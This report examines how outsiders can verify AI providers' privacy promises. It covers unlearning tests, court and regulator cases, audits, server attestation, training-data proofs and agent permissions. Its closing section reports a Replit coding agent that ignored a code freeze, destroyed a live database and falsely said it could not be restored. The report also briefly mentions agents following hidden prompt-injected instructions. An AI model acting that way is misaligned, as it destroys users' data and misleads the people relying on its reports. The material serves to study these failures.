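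Asking the model questions is no better. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models after several unlearning methods designed to preserve their general abilities. On average, the models kept 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. The researchers then stored each model's numbers less precisely, a common way to make models cheaper to run, and the figure rose to 83%. Much of the knowledge had only been hidden, and a tester who questioned the models before this change would have missed it.

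If a model still completes a planted random string after the company says it has removed the string, the removal didn't work. If the model stops completing it, that is weaker evidence of removal, because a company that knows about the test can suppress the string and keep everything else. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024) describes ways a dishonest provider could pass such checks while retaining what the model had learned. Stronger evidence has to come from the training process, for example cryptographic proofs about which data went into it.

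## What regulators and courts have accepted as proof

Users can't inspect a training set or a backup, but regulators and courts can demand a company's records. In the fullest trial of a privacy switch, though, Google admitted what it collected, so the case did not depend on finding hidden data. The jury had to decide what turning the switch off had led users to expect.

### Which gaps the law covers

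The FTC brings most of its privacy cases under a law against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Freeman and Bowling (2026) summarise the two tests in *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond*. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it would affect their choices about the product. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

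When a setting doesn't work as described, deception is usually easier to prove than unfairness, because the test for deception doesn't require anyone to have lost money. Materiality should rarely be in doubt, since people who search through a menu to turn something off presumably care about it. Unfairness matters more when a company has made no promise.

As Kochar and colleagues explain, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits companies from processing personal data unless they have one of six legal grounds, such as consent. It also requires them to explain what they do with the data, to keep it no longer than necessary, and to make consent as easy to withdraw as to give. Companies must be able to demonstrate that they comply, so a European regulator can ask a provider to show that its opt-out works. In a case brought by the FTC, the burden of proof is generally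 on the agency.

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) lets residents tell a business to stop selling their data or sharing it for targeted advertising. They can also do this through Global Privacy Control, a signal that a browser sends automatically to every website they visit. Kochar and colleagues note that California will require every browser to include the signal from 2027. This opt-out doesn't cover how a company uses the data for its own purposes, so it won't stop a chatbot's provider from training on a user's chats.

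The table is a rough guide to how these rules apply to each kind of gap.

| Gap | FTC deception test | GDPR | California's opt-out right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The setting fails | Covered | Usually covered | Covered if data is still sold or shared |
| The setting covers less than its label suggests | Covered if a reasonable user would expect more | Often covered, as poor transparency | Covered if data is still sold or shared |
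| Something else overrides the setting | Covered if the company hides the exception | Depends on the legal ground for the override | Covered only if the override leads to sale or sharing |
| The user misreads the setting | Covered only if the misreading is reasonable | Covered only if the explanation is unclear | Not covered |

### What "off" meant in *Rodriguez v. Google*

In 2020, Anibal Rodriguez and other smartphone users sued Google over a setting called Web & App Activity. The US District Court for the Northern District of California sent the case to trial in *Rodriguez v. Google LLC* (2025), which quotes Google's wording. Google's page told users to choose "which settings will save data in your Google Account". An additional option under Web & App Activity covered "activity from sites, apps, and devices that use Google services". Turning off Web & App Activity also turned off this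 option.

The data took the same route whether the option was on or off, until the last step.

1. App developers built Google's free analytics code into their apps. According to the plaintiffs' technical expert, 60% of the top apps contained it.
2. The code reported to Google how people interacted with advertisements, along with an identifier for the device.
3. Google checked the user's setting. If it was off, Google stored the report under a random identifier, apart from the data linked to the person's account.

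The switch did what Google had designed it to do. It decided how Google stored the data, not whether Google received it.

Google argued that this was what it had promised, because the page mentioned only data saved "in your Google Account". It said its privacy policy distinguished personal information from data that no longer identified anyone, and that users had agreed to both documents. It also said it didn't use the data to personalise ads and had barred its employees from linking the two sets of records.

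Judge Richard Seeborg found the wording ambiguous because the page didn't make it reasonably clear that Google would still collect the data and only separate it from the account. The privacy policy also didn't mention the setting when it defined personal information. He relied partly on an earlier appeal over Google's Chrome browser, in which the judges asked what a reasonable user would have understood from all the disclosures, including a specific promise that seemed to contradict the general policy.

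Seeborg noted that the plaintiffs had evidence that Google was technically able to use the data to build marketing profiles of people who had turned the setting off, but no evidence that it had done so.

The plaintiffs had strong evidence about what users believed, and much of it came from Google. *Rodriguez v. Google LLC* (2026), a post-trial order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes a survey Google commissioned in which participants expected the switch to stop Google from saving their activity. In an email, a Google employee wrote that the wording gave people a "false sense of security" and called it "very deceptive". Another document described it as "intentionally vague". Google had argued before the trial that such comments were ordinary suggestions for improving a product, some of them from people who didn't know the setting well.

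On 3 September 2025, the jury found Google liable for two kinds of invasion of privacy and awarded $425,651,947. That came to about $4 for each of the 98 million phones in the case, according to Fortune (2025). The plaintiffs' lawyers had asked for $31.15 billion. The jury rejected Google's argument that users had consented, but it cleared Google of breaking California's computer-access law and awarded no punitive damages.

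The claims against Google were brought under California privacy law rather than the FTC's deception test. The jury had to find that users reasonably expected privacy and that Google's conduct was highly offensive, which is harder to prove than that a statement was misleading.

### What has happened since the verdict

The plaintiffs then asked Seeborg to order Google to stop collecting the data, delete what it had, destroy any models built with it, and accept an outside monitor. They also wanted $2.36 billion of Google's profits. He refused all of this in January 2026, reasoning that the collection was not illegal in itself and that Google had corrected the misleading description. Google now warns on its page that, whatever the settings, it can collect and use "data that is not associated with your account".

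Google therefore closed the gap by promising less, and the switch still doesn't stop the collection. The plaintiffs objected that the new text was vague and that Google had added no new notice about the switch itself. Seeborg replied that no reasonable user would misunderstand the text. He may be right, but he reached that view by reading it himself, and his order mentions no survey of how users understand it. Researchers could show people the new page and ask them to predict what the switch does.

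MLex's *Google, plaintiffs denied judgment, new trial in US app-tracking case* (2026) reports that in late August 2026, Seeborg refused Google's request to overturn the verdict and the plaintiffs' request for a new trial. Google had cited an appeal ruling that cleared Microsoft over similar data collection. According to Shopifreaks' *Google loses a second bid to overturn the $425 million privacy verdict* (2026), Seeborg answered that nobody had accused Microsoft of misleading its users. Whether a company has to pay for collecting this kind of data may therefore depend on whether it told users it wouldn't.

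Google filed a notice of appeal in September, MediaPost's *Google Appeals $425M Privacy Verdict* (2026) reported, so the verdict may not survive.

The case suggests that an AI company may not be able to defend a misleading switch by pointing to its general privacy policy. A chatbot provider could face the same argument if it labels a switch "memory off" but explains elsewhere that it keeps using old chats. The case is less helpful to people who had no specific promise to rely on. Seeborg distinguished *Rodriguez* from an earlier case, which Google won because its general policy disclosed the tracking and no setting seemed to contradict it. That distinction may matter in the suit over ChatGPT's trackers, where OpenAI relies on its privacy policy.

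*Rodriguez* was also unusual because Google didn't dispute that it collected the data. When the facts are less clear, a lawsuit can fail much earlier. In July 2026, a judge dismissed a proposed class action that accused Google of using Gemini to track private emails, chats and video calls. Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now* reports that the plaintiffs hadn't given enough detail about what data Google had accessed. They may file a more specific complaint.

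### How California tested opt-outs

California's regulators have tested opt-outs as an outsider would, by using them and seeing what happens. In March 2025, the state's privacy agency fined the carmaker Honda $632,500, partly because Honda demanded more personal information than it needed from people who wanted to opt out and made refusing cookies take more steps than accepting them. In May, the agency fined the clothing retailer Todd Snyder about $345,000 because its opt-out tool had not worked for 40 days. The company blamed its outside supplier, but the agency held the company responsible.

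The most detailed test was of Healthline, a health website with around 6.5 million Californian visitors a month (Holland & Knight, 2025). In autumn 2023, investigators from the California Attorney General's office used three opt-outs together, including Global Privacy Control. After this "triple opt out", 82 pixels or other tags from advertising companies still ran on the site, according to Kelley Drye's *California AG Focuses on Contracts, Opt-Outs, and Consumer Disclosures in Healthline Settlement* (2025). The data sent to other companies included article titles, which can suggest that a reader has a particular illness.

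Using all three opt-outs at once made the result hard to dispute, because Healthline couldn't argue that the investigators had chosen the wrong one. But the result didn't show which opt-out had failed, so the investigators had to look at how the company had set up its systems. McDermott's *Healthline CCPA settlement signals increasing enforcement* lists two alleged causes. Healthline had misconfigured its cookie tool, so the banner didn't do what it described. It also relied on an industry contract under which advertising companies agree to respect opt-outs, but some of its partners had never signed it.

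An opt-out can work in the provider's own software and still fail at a partner, which matters when testing AI products. Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million in a settlement with California that also requires it to test its opt-outs, review its contracts and report to the state for three years, according to Inside Privacy's *California Attorney General Announces $1.55M CCPA Settlement with Healthline.com*.

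In February 2026, Disney agreed to pay $2.75 million, then the largest settlement under the law. An opt-out switch in one of its apps affected only that streaming service, and often only that device. Lowenstein Sandler (2026) notes that Disney also applied the Global Privacy Control signal only to the device that sent it, even if the person was logged in. A test on one device could easily have passed, so investigators had to opt out in one place and check the others.

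According to a lawyer quoted in IAPP's *California's attorney general issues largest CCPA fine to date*, the state reasoned that if a company can recognise a customer across its services for advertising, it should be able to apply that customer's opt-out across them. The same reasoning seems to apply to an AI provider that links a user's phone, browser and desktop app but keeps separate privacy choices for each.

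All four cases concern websites or streaming services, so they apply to AI products only by analogy. The analogy is close for trackers on a chatbot's web page, where an investigator could repeat the Healthline test almost unchanged. It is much weaker for memory, retention and training, which investigators can't check by watching browser traffic.

### Italy's case against OpenAI

In December 2024, Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT. It concluded that the company had trained on personal data without first establishing a proper legal basis and had not adequately informed people that it was doing so. It also criticised OpenAI for not reporting a data breach in March 2023 and for not checking users' ages. The authority ordered OpenAI to run a six-month publicity campaign in Italy explaining how it used data and how people could object. OpenAI called the fine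 disproportionate and appealed, and a court in Rome annulled it in 2026.

The authority did not find that OpenAI had ignored a setting someone had used. A regulator can establish poor transparency by comparing a company's notices with what it admits doing, but to show that an opt-out failed, it needs evidence of what happened to the data of people who opted out. Neither the fine nor its annulment is therefore evidence of whether ChatGPT's training switch worked.

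### Money, deletion and repairs

Even a large award can leave each user with little money. According to Law360's *'Exemplary Performance' Earns Google Users' Attys $146.8M*, a third of the *Rodriguez* award will go to the plaintiffs' lawyers. That leaves less than $3 a phone. In another case, over location data, Google agreed to pay $62 million to lawyers and outside organisations and nothing to individual users. An appeals court upheld the deal in August 2026 because paying everyone would be "infeasible", according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Google Privacy Deal With No Class Payouts*.

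Smaller groups of claimants can receive more money per person. The antivirus company Avast had promised to protect people from tracking, but the FTC alleged that it sold their browsing data to more than 100 companies. Freeman and Bowling report that the FTC returned $15.3 million to 103,152 people who filed claims, or about $148 each.

The FTC often can't get money for users. The Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the part of the law the agency had long used to seek refunds doesn't allow them. *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) repeats the agency's view that Congress could restore this power.

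Deletion orders matter more when a company has already built something with the data. Avast had to delete the browsing data and any models, algorithms or software developed with it, and Everalbum had to delete its face-recognition models. General Motors and its subsidiary OnStar allegedly sold drivers' location and driving data without proper consent. A January 2026 order against them also requires the companies that received the data to delete it. Freeman and Bowling think it is unclear whether the FTC will keep ordering companies to delete models.

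Repairing a setting is the remedy most likely to help its future users. Disney must make its opt-outs easy to use and apply them to all its streaming services. According to Willkie (2026), it must update the state every 60 days until the opt-outs comply, then report annually for three years. But Disney writes these reports itself, so an investigator who repeated the original test, without warning and on several devices, would provide better evidence that the repair had worked.

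### Can an outside assessor be trusted?

FTC orders often require a company to hire an outside assessor to review its privacy program every two years, sometimes for 20 years. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012. The accounting firm PwC assessed the period from 2015 to 2017 and concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were effective. During that period, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data about millions of its users through an outside app.

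The lawyer Megan Gray argued in a 2018 paper that these assessments were much weaker than the audits people took them for. An assessor could base a conclusion largely on management's statements about what the company did. If a company wrongly believes that its delete button works, as Amazon did with Alexa's location data, an assessor who accepts its word will repeat the mistake.

The FTC's next order against Facebook, in 2019, answered much of the criticism, at least on paper. It required assessors to gather their own facts, take samples and run tests, and barred them from relying primarily on management's statements. It also gave the FTC the power to approve or remove the assessor. But the company still pays the assessor, and outsiders can't easily judge the work, because the public versions of Facebook's earlier assessments were heavily redacted.

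An assessment of a whole privacy program can also miss a fault in a single setting. The assessor may confirm that the company has a procedure for handling opt-outs without testing an opt-out on several devices. A user who wants to know whether a setting works would learn more from a narrow test with published results than from a general finding that the program is effective.

### The FTC in 2026

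In January 2026, the FTC's head of consumer protection, Chris Mufarrige, said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" in the agency's rulemaking plans (Coyer, 2026, *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids’ Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking*). A month earlier, the agency had cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that could produce false product reviews. It cited the president's plan to remove obstacles to AI innovation.

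The FTC still brings cases over false promises, including those against OkCupid and Cox Media Group. The agency told the Senate in April that it would keep addressing unlawful conduct on privacy and data security. Mufarrige said children's privacy would play a big part. In September 2025, the FTC opened an inquiry into seven companies whose chatbots act as companions. By May 2026, the inquiry had led to no enforcement, according to Freeman and Bowling.

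Some expect the FTC to rely more on deception than on unfairness. Andrew Ferguson, who became its chairman in January 2025, had earlier disagreed with his colleagues' claim that keeping people's location data indefinitely was unfair in itself. On that view, a chatbot provider could keep every conversation forever if it said so clearly. A provider that promised to delete chats after 30 days but kept them for 60 would face more legal risk, even though it stored them for far less time.

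The FTC has also accepted test results as evidence about AI products. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent testing found it was about 53% accurate, and in 2025 the FTC ordered the company to stop making such claims without good evidence.

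## What evidence a provider can give that outsiders can check

Regulators usually see a company's records only after something has gone wrong. If a provider wants people to believe before then that its settings work as promised, it has to offer evidence itself. The table lists five kinds of evidence, starting with the one that requires the most trust.

| Evidence | Who chooses the scope | What someone checks | What a false statement could cost |
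|---|---|---|---|
| Policy or help page | The provider | Nothing | A deception case or lawsuit, if anyone finds out |
| Contract | Both sides, often on the provider's terms | Whatever the contract lets the customer inspect | Damages, often capped, and lost customers |
| Auditor's report | The provider's management | Procedures and samples of records | Both companies' reputations, though the auditor limits its liability |
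| Outside review of code and logs | The provider, with the reviewers it pays | One version of the code, for a fixed number of days | Both companies' reputations |
| Remote attestation | The engineers who decide what to measure | Which software a server is running, at each connection | Users' devices refuse to connect, or a harmful release stays in a public log |

### Policies, contracts and audits

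Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains why a policy is weak evidence. If a cloud AI service promises not to log certain data, researchers generally can't verify the promise, and the provider often can't guarantee it, because a later update may accidentally start logging the data. Apple was promoting an alternative, but Amazon's trouble with Alexa's location data supports its argument.

A customer can sue a provider for breaking a contract, but only after discovering the breach, and consumers rarely get to negotiate a contract. Providers also sign contracts with outside companies that handle chats for them, such as review and analytics firms, and European law allows those companies to act only on the provider's documented instructions. Christakis, in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, calls these real safeguards but notes that users typically can't find out who may access their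 conversations.

Many business customers ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period. SOC 2 reports describe the auditor's tests but usually stay confidential. A SOC 3 report is a shorter version that leaves the tests out.

Ernst & Young's *2025 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) concludes that Apple's controls over its Private Cloud Compute (PCC) servers were effective from July 2024 to July 2025. Apple's management set the scope of the examination, which focused on how Apple prepares and certifies the servers. The examination excluded Apple's devices, the performance of its AI, requests that go to ChatGPT, and the work of three companies that provide physical security at data centers.

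Apple's management also chose the criteria, selecting security, processing integrity and confidentiality from the auditing standard's five categories and leaving out availability and privacy. Readers of a chatbot provider's report should check whether it covers privacy and whether it covers the system that stores their chats.

The public version does not list what the auditors sampled. If an auditor checked 25 deletion requests and found no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 11%, by the same calculation used for a tester's own trials. Ernst & Young also makes most outside readers agree not to rely on the report and to give up any claims against the firm, so a consumer who relied on it would have little recourse if it was wrong.

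### Paying outsiders to read the code

Google and Meta both hired the security company NCC Group to examine their private AI systems. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes 100 person-days of work for Google, including 15 on the public summary. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) describes 115 person-days of work on WhatsApp's message summaries and reports 21 findings, of which Meta fixed 16.

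These reviews are far more specific than a SOC report, but they have gaps too. The Google review left out the phone apps and the AMD-based platform that isolates some of the servers. The WhatsApp review left out the outside companies the system depends on. It was based mainly on source code from the start of the project, and Meta was still changing that code.

Even if a reviewer finds that a program stores nothing, the provider can run a different program the next day. Remote attestation addresses this by letting a user's device check which software a server is running before sending it any data.

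### How an iPhone checks Apple's servers

Apple's PCC handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. The process works roughly like this:

1. Apple prepares a software release and publishes its measurement in a public log. The measurement is a fingerprint computed from the code, and any change to the code changes it. Apple can add entries to the log but can't remove one without outsiders being able to notice.
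2. When a server starts, its hardware measures the software and allows only code that Apple has approved.
3. The hardware signs the measurement, using a key that nobody can copy out of the chip. The signed statement also vouches for the server's public encryption key.
4. The iPhone checks the signature and looks for the measurement in the log.
5. If they match, the phone encrypts the request so that only the servers it has checked can read it. A server that fails the check gets nothing it can read.
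6. The server answers the request and deletes it. It also chooses a new random key for its disk at each restart, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable.

In an ordinary cloud service, staff with enough access could log in to a server during an outage and copy user data. Apple left remote login and general-purpose logging out of the PCC software, so adding either would change the software's measurement.

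Apple also tries to prevent anyone from singling out a particular user. An outside company relays each request to hide the phone's internet address, and the system that distributes requests has no information about who sent them. Someone who broke into one server would get a small share of requests from unknown people, which is much less useful to a spy than one chosen person's requests.

Researchers can download the software, compare it with the log and run a version of it on a Mac. Apple promises to publish each release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if an update replaces it. A release could therefore handle requests for almost three months before outsiders could examine it. Until then, they would have only its fingerprint, which shows whether the software has changed but not what it does.

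Apple makes both the servers' chips and the phone that checks them, so users still have to trust Apple's hardware. Apple photographs the components at high resolution before sealing each server, and an outside observer monitors the checks at the data center, but these steps protect mainly against tampering by others.

On 8 June 2026, Apple announced that some PCC requests would run on Google's cloud, using chips from Nvidia, Intel and Google. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the attestation of the most sensitive components depends on at least two independent vendors, so one dishonest or compromised vendor should not be able to fake it alone. But Apple said it would phase in the full protections during a summer preview, so for at least part of that time users were relying on Apple's plan for protections that were not all in place yet. Apple planned to publish the updated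 security guide and details of its research program later in the year.

### Google and Meta chose different checks

Google's Private AI Compute handles some requests from its Pixel phones, including those for Magic Cue suggestions and recording summaries. Meta's Private Processing runs AI features in WhatsApp. Both use hardware that isolates data from the rest of the server, but the user's device checks different things in each system.

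| | Apple PCC, original version | Google Private AI Compute | Meta Private Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the main chips | Apple | AMD and Google | AMD and Nvidia |
| What the user's device checks | The server's measurement, against Apple's public log | That the server can use a key Google releases only to approved software | The server's measurement, against a log kept by Cloudflare |
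| What the company has published or promised | Every release and some source code | Fingerprints of the server software | Software images and some source code |

The entries for Google come from its *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) and the NCC review. A Google system called Borg Prime checks each server's attestation against Google's reference values. If the server passes, another Google system lets it use the key the phone recognizes. The phone therefore relies on Google's judgment about the software. In November 2025, Google was still planning to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

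Anderson and colleagues concluded that this design protects users well against a rogue employee, but not if "Google, as a whole organization, decides" to expose their data. They argue that some version of this limit is unavoidable, because an AI model has to process readable data on somebody's chips, and whoever designs the chips could build in a way to copy the data. Computing on encrypted data would avoid this, but modern AI needs millions to billions of times more computation than that method can handle.

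Their argument shows that no provider can remove the need to trust a chip maker, but it doesn't explain why Google has to be the only judge of its own software. Apple and Meta had already designed systems in which the user's device compares the server's measurement with a log.

Meta spreads the trust more widely by having one outside company relay the messages and another keep the log, according to its *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025). NCC identifies these companies as Fastly and Cloudflare. Bakos Lang and colleagues write that users must still trust Meta not to collude with either company, to guard its signing keys, and not to hide malicious behavior in software it hasn't made public. They recommend that Meta publish all the source code and make the builds reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the code gets the same fingerprint.

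In May 2026, Meta extended the system to a private mode called Incognito Chat, which it says runs in an environment "that even Meta can't see". Reuters' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026) quotes Meta as saying it doesn't save these conversations. Rival private modes promise much less, because they leave the provider a temporary copy. NCC's 2025 review covered message summaries, so it can't confirm that Incognito Chat works as promised.

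### Flaws that attestation did not catch

A second security company, Trail of Bits, spent 12 weeks auditing Private Processing before its launch and found 28 problems, eight of them severe. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes several ways an attacker could have read the messages even though the phone had accepted an attestation.

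In one case, the server loaded a settings file after taking the measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have used the file to load extra code that copied every message to another server. The measurement would not have changed, so the phone would not have detected the extra code.

In another, the attestation had no timestamp or random value from the phone to tie it to the current connection. An attacker who broke into one server once could have saved its attestation and encryption keys, set up a fake server anywhere, and kept presenting the old attestation. The system also accepted what the server's firmware reported about its own security updates, so compromised firmware could falsely report that it was up to date.

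Meta fixed all three flaws. Of the 28 problems the audit found, it fully resolved 16, partly addressed four, and left eight minor ones unfixed, explaining why in each case. The audit is good evidence that outside review improves these systems, and a reason to be careful with new systems that no outsider has reviewed. Trail of Bits expects other companies to make similar mistakes.

Even correct attestation covers only what happens on the attested server, and messages can leak before they reach it. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) reports, as another of its 28 findings, that the app could log sensitive data about AI requests on the user's phone. Anyone who can see the encrypted traffic may also learn something from message lengths.

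The provider usually also writes the app that performs the check. WhatsApp's app is not open source, and NCC notes that verifying its behavior would take significant work. A dishonest update could skip the check or send a second copy of the message elsewhere. A traffic test might reveal the second copy, but not if it went to a server the app already contacts.

Physical attacks are another weakness. Researchers have published attacks on the AMD and Intel technologies that isolate data on a server, and some of these attacks require physical access to the machine. Meta responded to this risk partly by restricting which processors its system trusts. Apple assumes a sophisticated attacker might get into a server and tries to limit whose data that attacker could reach.

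Finally, a product may send only some of its requests to the protected system. If an iPhone user asks for an answer from ChatGPT, the request doesn't go through PCC, so PCC's protections don't apply. Pixel phones list Private AI Compute requests in their network logs, and Meta has promised a similar record in WhatsApp. A tester can use such a record to check whether a particular feature uses the private system.

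### Proving what went into a model

Attestation can show that a server doesn't store chats, which would also keep them out of training. A provider that does store chats needs another way to show that it didn't train on those from users who opted out. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a method called a proof of training data.

The developer first commits to the random numbers that set the model's starting point and the order of the data. Otherwise it could start from a model it had secretly trained on other data. During training it saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and records which data it used between them. It publishes a hash of these records so that others can detect any later change to them.

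A verifier then picks two neighboring checkpoints and repeats the training from the earlier one, using the recorded data. If the result closely matches the later checkpoint, the record for that stretch is probably accurate. Repeating every stretch would take about as much computation as the original training, so the verifier repeats only a sample of them.

Choi and colleagues also devised a test that takes less computation. Models briefly become especially good at predicting examples they have just seen. If a checkpoint shows no such improvement on the data the developer says it used just before that checkpoint, the developer probably didn't use that data. This catches a developer who lists data it never used. But someone who opted out worries that the developer used their chat and left it off the list, and the verifier can't run this test on a chat it doesn't know about.

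Repeating parts of the training can catch omitted data, but the chance of catching it depends on how widely the developer spread it. If training is divided into 1,000 stretches and the hidden chats are all in one, the verifier would have to repeat 950 stretches for a 95% chance of including that one. If the chats are spread over 30 stretches, repeating about 95 gives the same chance. If they are in every stretch, repeating any one is enough, as long as the chats changed the model noticeably.

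That last condition is a problem for small amounts of data. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the verifier has to accept small mismatches, and a few hidden chats might change the model by less than the allowed mismatch. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh reduced this problem in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) by making training exactly repeatable across three types of Nvidia chip, for models with up to 117 million parameters. The largest chatbot models are thousands of times bigger.

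The verifier also needs to see the training data, which might contain private chats. Cryptographic proofs can avoid this. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes a proof that doesn't reveal the data and takes a fraction of a second to check. But generating it took about 15 minutes per training step for a network with only 10 million parameters, which is far too slow for training a chatbot.

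If an honest provider had a faulty opt-out filter, its record would list the opted-out chats that the filter missed. A verifier could find a planted canary there with a simple text search, which is much more sensitive than the rank test on the finished model. The search would fail if the provider had removed identifying details or rewritten the chat as a practice problem. To catch those cases, the record would have to show where each training example came from, which the proof does not verify. No major chatbot provider appears to have published a proof of this kind for a consumer model.

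### Christakis's Sealed Mode

Many people tell chatbots things they would otherwise tell a doctor, and providers rarely promise that staff will not read those conversations, even in existing private modes. Christakis therefore proposes a separate Sealed Mode for sensitive subjects, starting with health. The provider would not train on sealed chats, show ads beside them or use them to choose ads elsewhere. It would keep them only briefly, and staff could not read them for routine quality checks.

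Unlike a temporary chat, Sealed Mode could save facts such as allergies and medication in a health profile. Users could read and delete this profile, and the ordinary chatbot could not use it. Christakis wants providers to back these rules with encryption and, where possible, isolated hardware, so that users depend less on a policy the company can change.

He cites Apple's and Meta's systems as evidence that this is feasible. They show that a company can process private requests for large numbers of people without keeping the requests. But both systems avoid storing anything between requests, and a health profile has to be stored somewhere. The user's phone could store it and send the relevant parts with each question, though a user who lost the phone might lose the profile too.

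The main objection to Sealed Mode is that people would use it to hide abuse, and that providers need access to stop them. In response, Christakis would limit the mode to health questions and have it refuse others. Automated checks could still look for dangers such as an imminent risk of suicide, and staff could read a chat only in rare cases that met written criteria, with a record for auditors. He says the aim is not to guarantee anonymity or protect illegal conduct. A provider would still have to obey a court order, but it would have less data to hand over.

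Limiting a health chat to health topics would stop someone from using it to write malware, but would do less about dangerous health questions, such as those about lethal doses. Automated checks can also run without staff seeing the chats. Google's and Meta's systems both already do this, using safety software inside the protected servers to check the AI's answers.

Abuse spread over many conversations is harder to catch without keeping data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave this reason for storing 30 days of data from its most capable models, calling the storage "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". Anthropic also expected the rule to be unpopular and possibly bad for business. This makes its explanation more believable, but doesn't prove that staff need to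 be able to read the data.

OpenAI previewed another approach in August 2026. Its Private Safety Processing keeps data in encrypted storage that the customer controls, and software searches for signs of abuse across related sessions. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention*, the customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI sees only the alert's category and severity unless the customer shares more.

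This supports Christakis's argument that safety monitoring doesn't always require the provider's staff to read chats. But OpenAI designed the system for businesses, which have reasons to investigate misuse by their own users. In a consumer chatbot, the customer who received the alert might be the person causing the harm, so Sealed Mode would need somebody else to receive serious alerts, and users would have to trust that person or organization.

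Christakis leaves open who should check Sealed Mode. Providers could declare that they follow the rules, an industry standard could set requirements, or a regulator could certify products. He accepts that certification might not keep up with product changes, but argues that without some independent check, Sealed Mode could become a marketing label. Attestation could help, because a certifier could approve a particular software release and users' devices could refuse to connect to any other.

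### The best evidence for five promises

The table lists both evidence that a provider can supply and tests that outsiders can run. Some of the strongest evidence is available only for certain products.

| Promise | Strongest available evidence | What users must still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| "We are not listening" | A switch that cuts power to the microphone, which an engineer has confirmed by measurement | That other units have the same wiring, and that no other device nearby is recording |
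| "We do not remember this" | Attested servers that keep nothing between requests, plus recall tests against an account that never had the information | That the attested code has no serious flaws, and that the app keeps no copy |
| "We deleted it" | For new data, attested servers that never store it; for stored data, an outside inspection that traces test records through every known system and backup | That the provider's list of systems is complete |
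| "We did not train on it" | Attested servers that never store chats; where the provider does store them, an outside inspection of the opt-out filter and training records | That engineers did not use an older, de-identified or rewritten copy |
| "We did not share it" | Recordings of traffic from the user's device, plus attested server code that limits outgoing connections | That the hardware is sound, and that no data leaves through features outside the attested system |

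## Testing whether an agent stays within its permissions

A permission is a setting that specifies what an AI agent may read or do and when it must ask first. It has to work before the agent acts. If it fails, the agent may send an email, buy a ticket or delete a database before anyone notices, and changing the setting afterwards won't undo the action. But permissions are easier to test than deletion or training settings, because actions leave traces in files, mailboxes and databases that a tester can own.

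### What stops the agent

Two products can offer the same setting, such as "Ask before deleting files", but enforce it quite differently. The difference matters most when the model makes a mistake.

| What enforces the limit | Example | If the model tries something forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to the model | "Don't change anything until Monday" | Nothing else stops it |
| A person who approves actions | A pop-up before each command | The person can stop it, if they read the request |
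| A classifier | A second AI model that reviews each action | The classifier usually stops it but misses some cases |
| The tool | An email tool that can only save drafts | That tool can't do it, but another tool might |
| The operating system | A sandbox, which separates the agent from the rest of the computer | The attempt fails unless the sandbox has a gap |
| The account's access rights | A database login that can only read | The database refuses, whichever tool the agent uses |

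Instructions, human approval and classifiers sometimes fail because they depend on judgment. Tools, operating systems and access rights follow fixed rules. Engineers can set those rules up wrongly, but they don't loosen when an agent misunderstands its task. However, the rules don't distinguish sensible emails from disastrous ones, so an agent with permission to send email can still send the wrong one.

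Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. The agent may be overeager, misjudge how much an action will affect, follow hostile instructions hidden in a web page or file, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic says it doesn't currently see the last in practice. In an example adapted from its incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches (separate versions of the code) from the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A login without the right to delete shared branches would have stopped the agent, whatever its reason.

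In 21 of 28 products, Kochar and colleagues found a documented way to limit which apps, sites, files or networks an agent can reach. In 19, they found a way to require approval before the agent acts. A help page may not explain which part of the system enforces the limit, so a tester may have to find out by experiment.

### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to stop changing the code. According to SaaStr, he warned it 11 times in capital letters, but it kept making changes. When its database queries came back empty, it ran destructive commands on live business data.

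Lemkin's code freeze was only an instruction to the model, so nothing protected the data once the agent ignored it. The agent could write directly to the live database, which it also used for development. SaaStr admits it had never imagined that the development and live databases were the same.

Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then told Lemkin he couldn't restore the database, but he recovered the data manually. A user who trusted that answer might have given up. The agent also said that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. A model produces such explanations in the same way as its other answers, so they are poor evidence of what caused the deletion.

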